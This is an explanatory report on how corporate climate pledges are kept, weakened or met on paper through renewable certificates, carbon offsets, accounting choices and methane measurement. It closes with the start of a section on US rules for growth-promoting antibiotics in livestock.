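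Microsoft's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 945%, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). Much of the rise came from the company's decision to stop buying a kind of renewable energy certificate that does little to add new clean power. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) shows that purchased electricity grew from nearly 2% of the company's emissions to 13%, which accounts for more than half of the total increase. Part of that increase therefore reflects stricter accounting, and data centre construction drove much of the rest.

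Microsoft says it is not lowering its ambition, but its sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, declined to tell Axios directly that the company was on track for 2030. Day (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* that Microsoft signed a deal in June 2026 to take power from a huge gas-fired plant planned in Texas, and told partners it would pull back from new carbon deals. The carbon removal projects it added in 2025 should remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, an average of about 1.5 million tonnes a year. That is less than a tenth of what Microsoft emitted in 2025, though it had already signed other projects.

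Amazon used to cite its carbon intensity, which fell as revenue grew, as evidence that it could expand without a matching rise in emissions. GeekWire reports that this measure rose in 2025 for the first time since 2019. It remains below its 2019 level, but total emissions, which determine the effect on the climate, reached 81 million tonnes, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (2026).

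Meta is the only one of the four companies to admit that its dates may have to change. It had pledged to keep its scope 3 emissions in 2030 at or below their 2021 level, but they are now more than double that. Two of its executives wrote that the company had set its goals expecting steady growth and falling clean energy costs. Meta has not said when it will decide whether to change the dates.

These explanations are plausible, because connecting new wind and solar farms to the grid takes years. But the companies also chose how fast to build. None of them promised to slow construction if clean power ran short, so when AI became the priority, they compromised on their climate targets instead. The other three can nominally keep their targets for several more years without consequences.

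### Targets that companies kept or strengthened

Most net-zero pledges have survived so far. In November 2026, 64% of the 1,957 listed companies that Net Zero Tracker follows had a net-zero target. In the United States the share fell from 52% to 51% in a year, despite intense political hostility, while in China it rose from 23% to 28%. Companies worldwide also made their climate goals more ambitious in 2024, according to an MSCI study summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This is consistent with the falling numbers in the Harvard database, because that database covers only companies listed in the United States.

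The American power company AEP repeatedly strengthened its targets. It promised to cut emissions by about 4% between 2003 and 2006, then by 10% between 2011 and 2020. By 2018 it was aiming for an 80% cut by 2050, and it later moved that deadline forward to 2030 and added a target of net zero by 2050. Aldy and colleagues describe this as a company gaining experience with modest goals before setting harder ones. Cheap gas and renewable energy also helped AEP by pushing coal out of American power generation during the same years.

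A company may set a tougher target even after missing earlier ones. Xcel Energy, another American power company, pledged to cut its emissions intensity by 7% by 2012 and missed. It then pledged to cut its total emissions by 23% from 2005 levels by 2017 and missed again, by Aldy and colleagues' calculations. In 2018 it promised a cut of 80% by 2030.

Net Zero Tracker found that 78% of companies with a net zero target had published a plan for meeting it, up from 69% a year earlier. Only 11% met all seven of the tracker's minimum standards for a credible target, up from 7%.

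## How a pledge can be met on paper: offsets, certificates and redefinition

Suppose a company emits 100 units of greenhouse gas a year and promises to halve that. It buys renewable energy certificates covering 25 units, sells a plant that emits 15 and buys carbon offsets for another 10. It then reports emissions of 50 and says it has kept its promise. But the certificates may come from a dam that has been running for decades, the plant's new owner may run it exactly as before, and the offsets may protect a forest that was never in danger. In that case the company has met its pledge without reducing the amount of gas that enters the air.

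How large a cut the company can report depends on the accounting rules.

| What the rules allow | Starting figure | Final figure | Reported cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates, the sale and offsets all count | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Offsets don't count | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Offsets don't count, and the sold plant comes out of the starting figure too | 85 | 60 | 29% |
| As above, and certificates don't count either | 85 | 85 | 0% |

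An auditor could honestly confirm any of these figures if the company stated which rules it had used, so verification gives little protection when the company chooses the rules.

### The base year, the unit and the boundary

A company can make a pledge easier to meet by choosing a base year in which its emissions were unusually high. If it normally emits 90 units but emitted 100 in the base year, it gets a 10% cut just by returning to normal. An unusual base year can have an innocent explanation, such as a lack of good data for earlier years. Using the average of several years would remove most of the advantage.

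An intensity target like Péchiney's lets a growing company report a cut while its total emissions rise. Intensity figures are still useful, because a clean producer that takes customers from a dirtier one may reduce emissions overall even as its own rise. Investors deciding whether a company is on a path to net zero also need the total. Climate Action 100+ (2026), a large investor group that presses companies on climate, has strengthened the assessment of absolute emissions in its company benchmark.

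A company can also move emissions outside the boundary of its target. If a brewery closed its bottling plant and paid a contractor to bottle its beer, the emissions would move from scope 1 to scope 3, and a target covering only scopes 1 and 2 would no longer include them. Leaving out scope 3 is not always an evasion, but companies that promise in a headline to "halve our emissions" rarely mention the omission there.

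### Selling a polluting plant

Companies often sell factories, mines and oil fields, usually for reasons unrelated to climate. Under standard accounting rules, a company should recalculate its base-year emissions after a large sale, so the starting figure in the table falls from 100 to 85. If the company skips this step, the sale counts as a cut in its emissions.

When a company sells a plant, the plant's future emissions depend on the buyer, which might close it, invest in cleaning it up, or run it for longer than the seller would have. If the buyer publishes no emissions data, outsiders can no longer track what the plant emits. A seller that wanted credit for a real reduction could make closure a condition of the sale, or keep publishing the plant's emissions.

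### Renewable energy certificates

A renewable energy certificate gives its owner the right to claim one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. Companies can buy certificates separately from the electricity they use. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a non-profit whose accounting rules most large companies follow, requires companies to report two emissions totals for purchased electricity (Langer and Brander, 2024). The location-based total reflects the average emissions of the grids where the company operates. The market-based total also takes account of the company's certificates and clean power contracts.

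A factory that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would have a location-based total of 400 tonnes. If it bought 1,000 certificates, its market-based total would be zero. Such certificates have historically cost less than €3 each, according to *Ensuring low-emission electricity purchasing requires a broader systems perspective*, so the factory could remove the 400 tonnes from its market-based total for under €3,000.

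Certificates sell for so little that they give investors little reason to build new plants. Of the certificates used in Germany in 2017, 90% came from hydropower and 83% from generators more than 20 years old, so most of the money went to plants that were already running. The rules on when and where the electricity is generated are also loose. NRDC's *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting* gives the example of a company that could claim solar energy generated in Texas powers its Pennsylvania factory at night, months later.

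Anders Bjørn and three colleagues estimated the effect of certificates on companies' reported emissions in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022). The 115 companies they studied reported cutting their electricity emissions by 31% between 2015 and 2019. Without the certificates, the fall was about 10%, according to Newswise. If companies kept buying certificates at the same rate, 42% of their pledged cuts in electricity emissions would not be real, according to Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*. These estimates assume that certificates have no effect on emissions, which fits most of the evidence but will understate some buyers' cuts.

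In a later study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) recalculated the figures of 206 companies, counting only certificates that met stricter rules. The rules covered how near and how new the generators had to be and whether the buyer had a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a generator's electricity. The combined emissions cut fell only from 21% to 17%, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%, presumably because many had been only just on course. A few companies would have looked better under the stricter rules because they had already replaced weak certificates with better ones.

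Some purchases do fund new supply. A developer that wants to build a wind farm can borrow more easily if a company has agreed to buy its power for 15 years. John Powers of the energy company Schneider Electric told ESG Today that buyers need to be able to pool their demand across a wide area to support new projects, and that strict local rules would steer money away from such projects. A company might well do more for the climate by financing a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid abroad than by buying power from an old dam nearby. But that is an argument for reporting the solar farm's effect separately, since its power never reaches the company's own factory.

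Since 2021, American public companies' electricity emissions have fallen on both the location-based and market-based measures, but more sharply on the market-based one, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Emission Impossible* (2026). A cleaner grid lowers the location-based total without any effort by the company, so even that fall is weak evidence of what the companies' pledges achieved.

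### How an offset is supposed to work

A carbon offset, or credit, is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. This requires additionality, meaning that the project would not have happened without the money from selling credits. Selling credits from a wind farm that would have been profitable without them does not reduce emissions any further.

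Most projects also need a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without them. Suppose a developer predicts that loggers will clear 1,000 hectares of a forest in a year, protects the forest, and loggers clear only 100. The developer can sell credits for 900 hectares. If loggers would have cleared only 150 hectares without the project, it saved 50, and 17 out of every 18 credits represent no forest saved. Thales West, an environmental scientist, told Eos that developers have an incentive to exaggerate because the more "catastrophic" the baseline, the more credits they can claim.

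Even with an accurate baseline, a forest offset overstates the saving if loggers move to the next valley, a problem researchers call leakage. The saving must also last, because much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the air for centuries, and a protected forest can burn down long before then.

### What evaluations of offsets have found

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, examined 27 projects in six countries. They compared each site with a combination of unprotected areas that had been losing forest at a similar rate before the project began, a method called synthetic control. Any later difference in forest loss is an estimate of the project's effect. Only 6 of the 26 sites they could assess showed evidence of reduced deforestation.

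The best results were in Peru, where projects saved an average of about 690 to 1,270 hectares a year, depending on the comparison areas. Their baselines had predicted losses of 3,661 hectares a year. For the 18 projects with enough data, West and colleagues estimated that 5.5 million of a potential 89 million credits, or about 6%, represented real reductions.

*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) found mistakes in these calculations. It corrected the data and compared the results with the credits actually issued, which raised the share of real credits by 62%, from about 6% to about 10%. The criticism is substantial but does not change the main finding.

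*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, not just forest projects. It estimated that 812 million of the 972 million credits covered probably did not represent real reductions. On that average, the 10 units of offsets in the example at the start would represent less than 2 units of real reductions. Results varied widely by project type.

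| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction found |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% |

Like some industry codes, the American forestry projects can attract the wrong members. The rules often set the baseline at the average amount of carbon in similar forests nearby. Owners who had cut fewer trees than average for decades could therefore join and sell credits without changing anything.

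In the largest of these studies to cover only forest projects, published in *Science* in October 2025, Tang and colleagues assessed 52 projects and estimated that about 13% of tradable credits represented real reductions. According to iDiv, a German research centre that took part, buyers had used 127 million credits to offset their emissions by the end of 2022, but only about 35 million of all the credits issued were likely to be real.

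In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. Overall, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 26 times. The average project had overclaimed by a factor of about four, but the overall figure is higher because a few big projects sold so many credits.

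These studies are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same projects and West co-wrote three of the four. Their results for individual projects also differ, because they depend heavily on which forests researchers choose for comparison. But Tang's team worked separately and also found that most credits did not represent real emissions reductions.

Swinfield and colleagues also tested an industry objection that public satellite maps miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect. In 36 project areas, the public map showed more deforestation than the projects had reported. A better explanation for the over-crediting is that developers had compared their forests with places that were easier to reach and already less forested, where more clearing was likely. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* concludes that hidden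 differences between the forests can't account for the over-crediting either, though it could test this for only 23 projects.

### Why poor credits keep selling

Companies have a financial incentive to buy bad carbon credits, which cost less than good ones and can be used to subtract the same tonne from their accounts. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) describes similar incentives for others in the market. Developers choose and pay the firms that verify their projects, and registries earn a fee on each credit they issue. The 20 companies that used the most credits between 2020 and 2023 got 87% of them from types of project prone to overstating their climate benefits, according to a study the paper cites.

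Credits can even encourage pollution. Under one United Nations scheme, factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and SF6 responded by producing more of these gases.

Romm and colleagues conclude that most popular types of offset have problems that better rules can't fix. The few exceptions include capturing landfill gas, some cookstove projects and removing carbon dioxide for permanent storage underground. In *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), a summary from the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, they call for phasing out most credits except those from permanent removal.

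Swinfield and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. They estimate that 36 of the 44 forest projects reduced deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. Julia Jones, one of the team, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that bad credits "do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". The team wants far fewer credits at a higher price.

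Both views can be right, because protecting a forest can be worth the money even if it doesn't cancel out a company's emissions. A company could pay for the project and say so without subtracting anything from its own emissions total, which Romm and colleagues call a contribution claim. This would probably raise less money, because many buyers are paying to lower their reported total.

### The dispute at the Science Based Targets initiative

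The SBTi prohibited companies from using offsets to show progress towards their targets, but *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?* reports that some companies with approved targets still did so. In 2023 the SBTi asked for evidence on carbon credits. Romm and colleagues report that none of the 71 relevant submissions identified what makes a credit effective. In April 2024 the SBTi's trustees announced a plan to let companies use credits towards scope 3 targets, and many of its staff objected publicly.

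The SBTi published a new version of its net-zero standard in June 2026, which companies can use from February 2027. Its technical chief told S&P Global (2026) that carbon credits complement a company's own cuts. Companies can earn separate, voluntary recognition for taking responsibility for emissions they haven't yet eliminated, according to SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document* (2026). This is close to a contribution claim, as long as companies don't present the recognition as a cut in emissions.

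The new standard is stricter on electricity in some ways. Trellis reports that companies must set a separate scope 2 target and that the clean power they claim must come from the region where they use electricity. That should rule out the Texas solar claim in Pennsylvania. But the SBTi only recommends matching electricity use with clean power hour by hour, and it has given companies more ways to set their targets. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that SBTi approval may no longer separate ambitious targets from those that barely meet the minimum.

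### The fight over hourly matching

Companies can currently match the electricity they use with clean power produced at any time in the same year and across a wide area. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has proposed requiring that the clean power come from the same grid in the same hour, according to Fortune (2026). Almost half of the Fortune Global 500 have net-zero targets that rely on the existing rules, so the change would force many companies to report less progress or spend more.

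In April 2026, more than 60 companies, including Apple, Amazon and General Motors, asked for some of the changes to be optional, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In the Protocol's consultation, 22% of all respondents strongly supported hourly matching, compared with 12% of businesses. Nonprofits and academics were split, so companies with something to lose were not the only opponents. Common objections were that the rule would discourage clean energy purchases and be hard to administer.

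The Protocol has accepted that its draft needs changes, but there was still no compromise in August 2026. Powers told Trellis that fewer companies signed contracts for new wind and solar power in 2026, partly because prices rose and partly because buyers wanted to know the rules first.

### Outside graders

The *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* grades large companies on details missing from their headline targets, including which emissions they have counted and how they plan to cut them. Researchers at NewClimate Institute, a German think tank, produce it with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. They spend days looking for these details in sustainability reports, CDP answers and press releases.

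The 2025 edition covered 20 companies in technology, fashion, food and cars, and none reached the middle grade (Carbon Market Watch, 2025). Over four editions, the researchers have assessed 55 companies and given none an overall rating of "high integrity" (NewClimate Institute, 2026). Their criteria are demanding and some companies dispute their findings, so the grades partly reflect their own view of what companies should do. They also found good practice, such as H&M's aim for its suppliers to use only renewable electricity by 2030.

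### A test for any pledge

Readers who don't have days to spend on one company's reports can still learn a lot by asking who picked the measure, who can change it, and whether the company still reports the old measure after a change. The same questions apply to the readership limit that defines a youth magazine, the stated purpose of a dose of antibiotics, or the wording on a packet of meat.

A company that chooses its own measure will probably choose one that suits it. An outside standard helps, but less than it seems to if it offers many options or if the companies it covers can get it loosened. A company can also change its measure for the better, as Microsoft did when it stopped buying a weak type of certificate.

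Anyone can judge a change if the company publishes both figures for a few years. The company in the example could publish all four rows of its table and explain why it prefers the first. If it publishes only the 50%, readers cannot tell that the other rows exist.

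## Independent measurement: oil and gas methane pledges

Methane from oil and gas fields is unusual among emissions because outsiders can measure it without the company's help. A company that publishes only its most flattering figure therefore risks being contradicted. Methane is the main component of natural gas and escapes from wells, tanks, compressors and pipelines. It is invisible but absorbs infrared light in a recognisable pattern, so instruments on aircraft and satellites can detect a plume and estimate how much gas is escaping.

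Methane pledges should also be fairly cheap to keep. The International Energy Agency's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* puts methane from oil and gas operations at 81 million tonnes a year. The agency estimates that companies could avoid about 30% of all fossil fuel methane at no net cost, because the gas they saved would be worth more than the repairs. BP's abandoned promise to produce less oil offered no such saving.

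### What the companies promised

Most of these pledges concern methane intensity, the methane a company emits divided by the gas it sells. A company that emits 2 tonnes of methane for every 1,000 tonnes of gas it sells has an intensity of 0.2%, which the industry generally treats as near zero. Other pledges concern routine flaring, the burning of gas produced alongside oil when a company has no way to use or sell it.

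| Pledge | Who made it | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Routine Flaring by 2030 (World Bank, 2015) | Governments and oil companies | No routine flaring at new oil fields, and an end to it at existing fields by 2030 |
| Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI) | 12 large companies | Average methane intensity well below 0.2% by 2025, and near-zero methane from the sites they operate by 2030 |
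| Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0, 2020) | 163 companies by 2026 | A reduction target that each company sets for itself, annual reports and better measurement |
| Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter (2023) | About 50 companies at launch | Near-zero methane from production and no routine flaring by 2030, and net-zero operations by 2050 |

The flaring pledge covers only "routine" flaring, so companies may still flare gas for safety. Satellites can detect a flare but not the operator's reason for lighting it. The IEA estimates that ending all non-emergency flaring would free about 100 billion cubic metres of gas a year, so with four years to go the pledge is far from kept.

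OGCI's members include Aramco, ExxonMobil, Shell and BP (Bush, 2026). Their intensity target covers only the sites they operate. If a company owns 40% of a field that another firm runs, its target leaves out that field's leaks. Selling a plant similarly removes the plant's emissions from a company's accounts.

OGMP 2.0, run by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), is stricter about measuring emissions than about cutting them. It has five reporting levels. At Level 1 a company gives one emissions figure for a whole country or venture, and at Levels 2 and 3 it breaks the figure down by type of source, using standard estimates. Level 4 requires measurements of individual sources. At Level 5 the company also measures whole sites and explains any difference between the two totals. According to OGMP 2.0 (2026), members have three years to reach the top standard at sites they operate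 and five years at those they only part-own. The requirement covers sites that together produce 95% of a company's emissions.

UNEP checks members' plans and data, which is more verification than most industry codes have had. But its "Gold Standard" goes to companies that "strive for" Level 5, so a company can hold the label without having reached that level. Based on 2024 data, almost a third of the world's oil and gas production was at Gold Standard or within a year or two of it, but only 7% had reached Level 5.

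### Counting valves and measuring the air

Companies have traditionally estimated their methane emissions by counting equipment. They multiply the number of valves, pumps and tanks by an emission factor, the average amount that each type emits. This works reasonably well for equipment that releases a little gas by design, but it misses emissions from faults, such as a hatch stuck open or a flare that has gone out and is releasing unburned gas.

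Suppose a company sells 1 million tonnes of gas a year. It has 1,000 gas-driven controllers that emit an average of 1 tonne each and 10,000 other parts that emit 0.1 tonnes each, so it reports 2,000 tonnes of methane, an intensity of 0.2%. An aerial survey then finds a few faulty tanks that together release 800 kilograms an hour. Over a full year, that would add about 7,000 tonnes and raise the measured intensity to 0.9%. The company would have reported less than a quarter of its emissions, even if it had counted all its equipment honestly.

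Methane intensity also depends on the denominator. OGCI divides methane by the gas that companies sell, while the IEA divides it by the energy in both the oil and the gas. If the company also sells oil containing three times as much energy as its gas, its measured intensity is 0.9% by OGCI's method but just over 0.2% by the IEA's, even though the tanks leak the same amount. Both methods are defensible, since oil wells also leak methane, but a percentage from one cannot be compared with a target written for the other.

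### What the aircraft found

In 2024 Evan Sherwin, then at Stanford University, and colleagues published the largest test of the official American figures. They combined about a million measurements of individual sites from 15 aerial surveys of six regions that together produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. Losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one gas-rich region to 9.63% in an oil-focused region where drilling was expanding fast. The average was about 3%, roughly three times the government's estimate.

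Sherwin told the Associated Press that about 1% of sites caused around half of the emissions in most cases (*US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). A company can therefore cut a large share of its methane emissions by finding and fixing a few sites. This concentration also explains why averages for each type of equipment can be so inaccurate.

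In the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado that the aircraft covered, measured emissions matched or fell below the government's estimates, according to Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher*. Pennsylvania's wells mostly produce gas, so an operator loses some of its main product with every leak. At an oil well the gas is a by-product, and an operator without a pipeline may lose money by collecting it. Colorado has regulated oilfield methane since 2014, which may help explain its result, though the states also differ in geology and equipment.

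The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, flew its own instrument over 12 basins that produce about 70% of onshore American oil and gas. EDF's *New data show US oil gas methane emissions over four times higher* reports that individual basins lost from less than 1% to nearly 8% of the gas they produced. The average was about 1.6%, or eight times the industry's 0.2% target. Sherwin's average was much higher, but the two teams flew over different areas in different years, so the difference does not show that leaks fell. Both teams agree that official estimates were much too low and that some basins lose several times as much gas as others.

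### What the instruments miss

Every instrument has a detection limit, a leak rate below which it cannot distinguish a plume from the background, so a field where a satellite finds no plume may still be leaking. The IEA explains that satellites with wide, frequent coverage detect only the largest plumes, while sharper ones such as GHGSat find smaller leaks but must be pointed at a chosen area. Small leaks can add up. The smaller American wells produce 6% of the country's oil and gas but may account for up to half of the methane from its oil and gas fields, according to NPR's *Trump says he's ending restrictions on climate-warming methane from oil drilling* (2026). Sherwin's team used simulations to add leaks too small for its aircraft to detect.

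Many large leaks are also intermittent. Suppose a tank releases 1 tonne an hour, but only a tenth of the time. A single flight has a 90% chance of missing the leak. If the flight detects it and analysts assume it is continuous, they will estimate 8,760 tonnes a year when the true figure is 876. Across thousands of such tanks, these errors largely cancel out because about a tenth of the tanks will be leaking when the aircraft passes. Regional totals are therefore more reliable than figures for individual sites, so it is easier to show that an industry underreports its emissions than that a particular company does.

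Even when two instruments measure the same place, their readings can be hard to reconcile. *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025) compares observations from satellites that passed over the same sources at nearly the same time, in one case 97 seconds apart. A lower reading could still be due to the instrument, the method of calculation or a real change in the leak.

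Investigators must then work out which company the plume came from. Wind carries gas across site boundaries, and different firms' wells, pipelines and processing plants can be within a few hundred metres of one another. An operator can plausibly blame its neighbour unless the image is sharp or someone visits the site.

EDF built a satellite, MethaneSAT, to measure methane across whole basins, including the scattered small leaks that other satellites miss. It launched in March 2024, and EDF lost contact with it in June 2025. The IEA reports that its data covered major onshore basins in 16 countries and closely matched the agency's estimates in the ten countries where coverage was good. Dozens of other satellites can detect methane, but the loss of MethaneSAT shows that independent measurement can be fragile when it depends on a charity and a single satellite.

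### Whether members leak less

In 2021, company pledges to reach near-zero methane emissions covered less than 20% of the world's oil and gas production. They now cover more than half, yet the IEA sees no sign that methane emissions from fossil fuels are falling. Methane emissions per unit of oil and gas produced have fallen by about 10% since 2019, enough to offset growing output. The pledges may deserve some credit for that, but they were rarely the only influence, because less than 10% of global production is covered by a company pledge without a matching national one.

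OGMP 2.0 reports that its Level 5 sites had a methane intensity of around 0.1% in 2024, measured against the energy in their oil and gas. Estimates of the industry average are 10 to 20 times higher. The comparison is weak because the first companies to finish measuring their sites were probably already among the best run. Norway had 32% of its production at Level 5, compared with 7% worldwide, and has the lowest methane intensity of any country. But it banned non-emergency flaring in 1971, almost 50 years before OGMP 2.0 existed, and began taxing flared and vented gas in 2015.

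OGMP 2.0 covers none of Saudi Arabia's production, yet the IEA ranks the country's producers among the better performers.

Members also report far less methane than others estimate. The 163 members produce 43% of the world's oil and gas and reported about 2.5 million tonnes of methane, according to The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull 'emergency brake' on warming* (2026). That is about 3% of the IEA's estimate for the whole industry. For both figures to be right, non-members would have to emit more than 20 times as much methane per unit of production as members do. From its flights, EDF estimated that the 12 American basins alone emit about 7.5 million tonnes a year, and members account for about half of American production.

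Some of the gap exists because new members have not yet reported and nobody knows the global total precisely. Members calculated more than two-thirds of their 2.5 million tonnes from detailed measurements, but the total would still be too low if their figures for the rest are far too low. EDF notes that measured totals tend to be higher at first, as companies find leaks that their estimates had missed. A rising figure may therefore mean that a company has started measuring, and ranking companies by reported methane rewards those that haven't. A fair test of whether membership reduces emissions would compare aerial measurements of similar member and non-member sites before and after the members joined.

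Measurement has helped some companies find sources of methane they can reduce. The Australian producer Woodside traced 70% of the methane at one facility to three turbines, and UNEP estimates that running them differently could cut emissions by 700 tonnes a year. According to EDF, 31 operators now report at Level 5 for at least half of their emissions, up from seven in 2023.

### What happens after an alert

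UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System uses satellite data to find large plumes and notifies the government and, where possible, the operator, neither of which has to respond. It had issued more than 5,000 alerts by June 2026, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026).

At first, hardly anyone responded to satellite methane alerts. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) puts the response rate at 12%. Argus Media describes this as a twelve-fold increase in a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 1%. By July 2026 the rate had reached only 13%, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). Ten countries respond to at least 80% of their alerts, a level UNEP wants the world to reach by 2030. The large differences between countries suggest that a willing government matters more than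 better satellites.

A response may be only a reply, so repairs are a better measure. *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reports that UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries by November 2026. Five of these, confirmed since June, accounted for 125,000 tonnes of methane. UNEP compares the total effect to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, which is about 1.3 million tonnes by the same conversion.

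One source can trigger many alerts, so 46 repairs and 5,000 alerts do not imply that operators fixed fewer than 1% of the leaks. Unless the operator explains what it did, an apparent repair may be a leak that stopped on its own. Still, the IEA estimates that if every country had dealt with its 2025 alerts on the recommended timetable, methane emissions from oil and gas would have been about 6 million tonnes lower, or roughly 7%.

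### Two governments moving in opposite directions

The American government came close to backing both the alerts and the pledges with legal requirements. In March 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule that covered existing wells as well as new ones. The rule's Super Emitter Program required companies to investigate and repair major releases, even when someone else had found them.

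A 2022 law had added a fee of up to $1,500 a tonne on excess methane. For oil and gas producers, "excess" meant above 0.2% of the gas they sold, so they would have paid for exceeding roughly the level that OGCI's members had promised. The company in the example would have owed $10.5 million based on its measured emissions of 9,000 tonnes, which were 7,000 tonnes above the limit, but nothing based on the 2,000 tonnes it reported. A penalty tied to emissions therefore depends on accurate measurement, but it also gives companies a reason to resist better measurement.

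The federal government has since weakened both measures. Congress struck down the rules for collecting the fee and paused the fee itself for ten years. The fee is still in the statute, as *Implications of the Endangerment Finding Rescission*, by the American law firm Van Ness Feldman, points out, although news reports often call these changes a repeal. EPA's *Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review* (2025) confirmed later deadlines for complying with the 2024 rule. In April 2026 the agency loosened the requirements on flares and vented gas by more than it had first proposed, according to Harvard's environmental law programme (Harvard EELP, 2026).

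According to EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026), the agency proposed a much wider rollback on 27 October 2026, which it expects to save the industry $45 billion. NPR reports that the proposal would end the Super Emitter Program and relax the standards for small wells. President Trump said he was "officially terminating" the rules, but the agency was still holding public hearings on the proposal in mid-November.

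Oil companies had prepared for this argument for years. *'And Not Much More'*, an investigation by the industry monitoring group Fieldnotes, quotes notes from a private meeting of executives in 2017 that describe starting with voluntary action, after which "that (and not much more) becomes the regulation". Fieldnotes counted at least 38 discussions of methane rules between the industry and EPA staff in the administration's first year. It found that most companies now want to keep some rules, but without strict requirements, outside monitoring or fines. Fieldnotes is openly critical of the industry, and several of those it contacted disputed its account of their aims, but the 2017 notes fit the theory that companies use pledges to influence later rules.

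UNEP says that OGMP 2.0, a voluntary scheme, now forms the basis of the European Union's methane regulation, according to Argus Media. From 2030 this stricter regulation will limit the methane intensity of imported oil, gas and coal, including imports from producers that never made a pledge. Gas exporters in the United States may have to measure their methane for European customers even if their own government stops asking them to.

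The import limit may do more to change who buys the gas than to reduce how much methane escapes. By 2027 Level 5 sites should produce more oil and gas than the EU, Japan and South Korea import between them, so European buyers could switch to clean fields while leakier ones supplied everyone else. Total emissions would then change little, as when a company buys certificates from an old dam. Such switching would become harder if enough large importers set a limit. The IEA estimates that emissions would fall by more than 12 million tonnes if imports to the EU, Britain, China, Japan and South Korea all reached a methane intensity of 0.2%.

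OGMP 2.0 grew from 153 members to 163 in the year to October 2026, even though a company that made its pledge only to avoid American regulation should by now be losing interest. European demand is a likely reason, and joining also commits a company to much less than the American rule would have. The harder test will come in 2030, when the promises of near-zero methane fall due.

Governments can act before they establish how much each company emits. The IEA estimates that if every country limited flaring and venting, required regular leak inspections and repairs, and set standards for equipment, methane emissions from oil and gas would fall by more than half. An inspector can check whether a company has repaired a leaking tank without knowing how much methane the company emits each year.

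## A voluntary request backed by legal powers: antibiotics for growth in US livestock

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted American farmers to stop using medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster, so it asked drug companies to remove that use from their labels, a change that is easy to check. The companies agreed, and federal law then made it illegal for farmers to put the drugs in feed for growth. Annual sales of the drugs fell by a third when the change took effect in 2017, but rose by 16% in 2024.

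### What farmers use the drugs for

Farmers give livestock antibiotics for four purposes. The table follows the definitions in the FDA's *Defining Durations of Use for Approved Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs* (2026) and in the agency's earlier policy on using antibiotics for growth.

| Purpose | Which animals get the drug | Legal in feed since 2017? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Only animals diagnosed with the disease | Yes, on a vet's order |
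| Control | A whole group, after a diagnosis in some of its members | Yes, on a vet's order |
| Prevention | A group with no diagnosed cases, when a vet expects the disease to appear or spread | Yes, on a vet's order |
| Growth | Healthy animals, to gain weight faster or on less feed | No |

Growth promotion and disease prevention can look the same on a farm, because in both cases healthy animals eat medicated feed, often for a long time.

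If five pigs in a barn of 1,000 fall ill, treating them for five days takes 25 daily doses. Feeding the whole barn a tenth of that dose for 100 days uses 400 times as much of the drug and exposes the bacteria in 1,000 animals instead of five. A full dose also kills many bacteria that have only slight resistance, while a low dose may kill only the most susceptible ones, leaving the rest to multiply and perhaps become more resistant. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in 1997 concluded that long exposure to low doses may favour resistant bacteria more than a short course at full strength, according to the FDA's *The Judicious Use of Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs in Food-Producing Animals* (2012).

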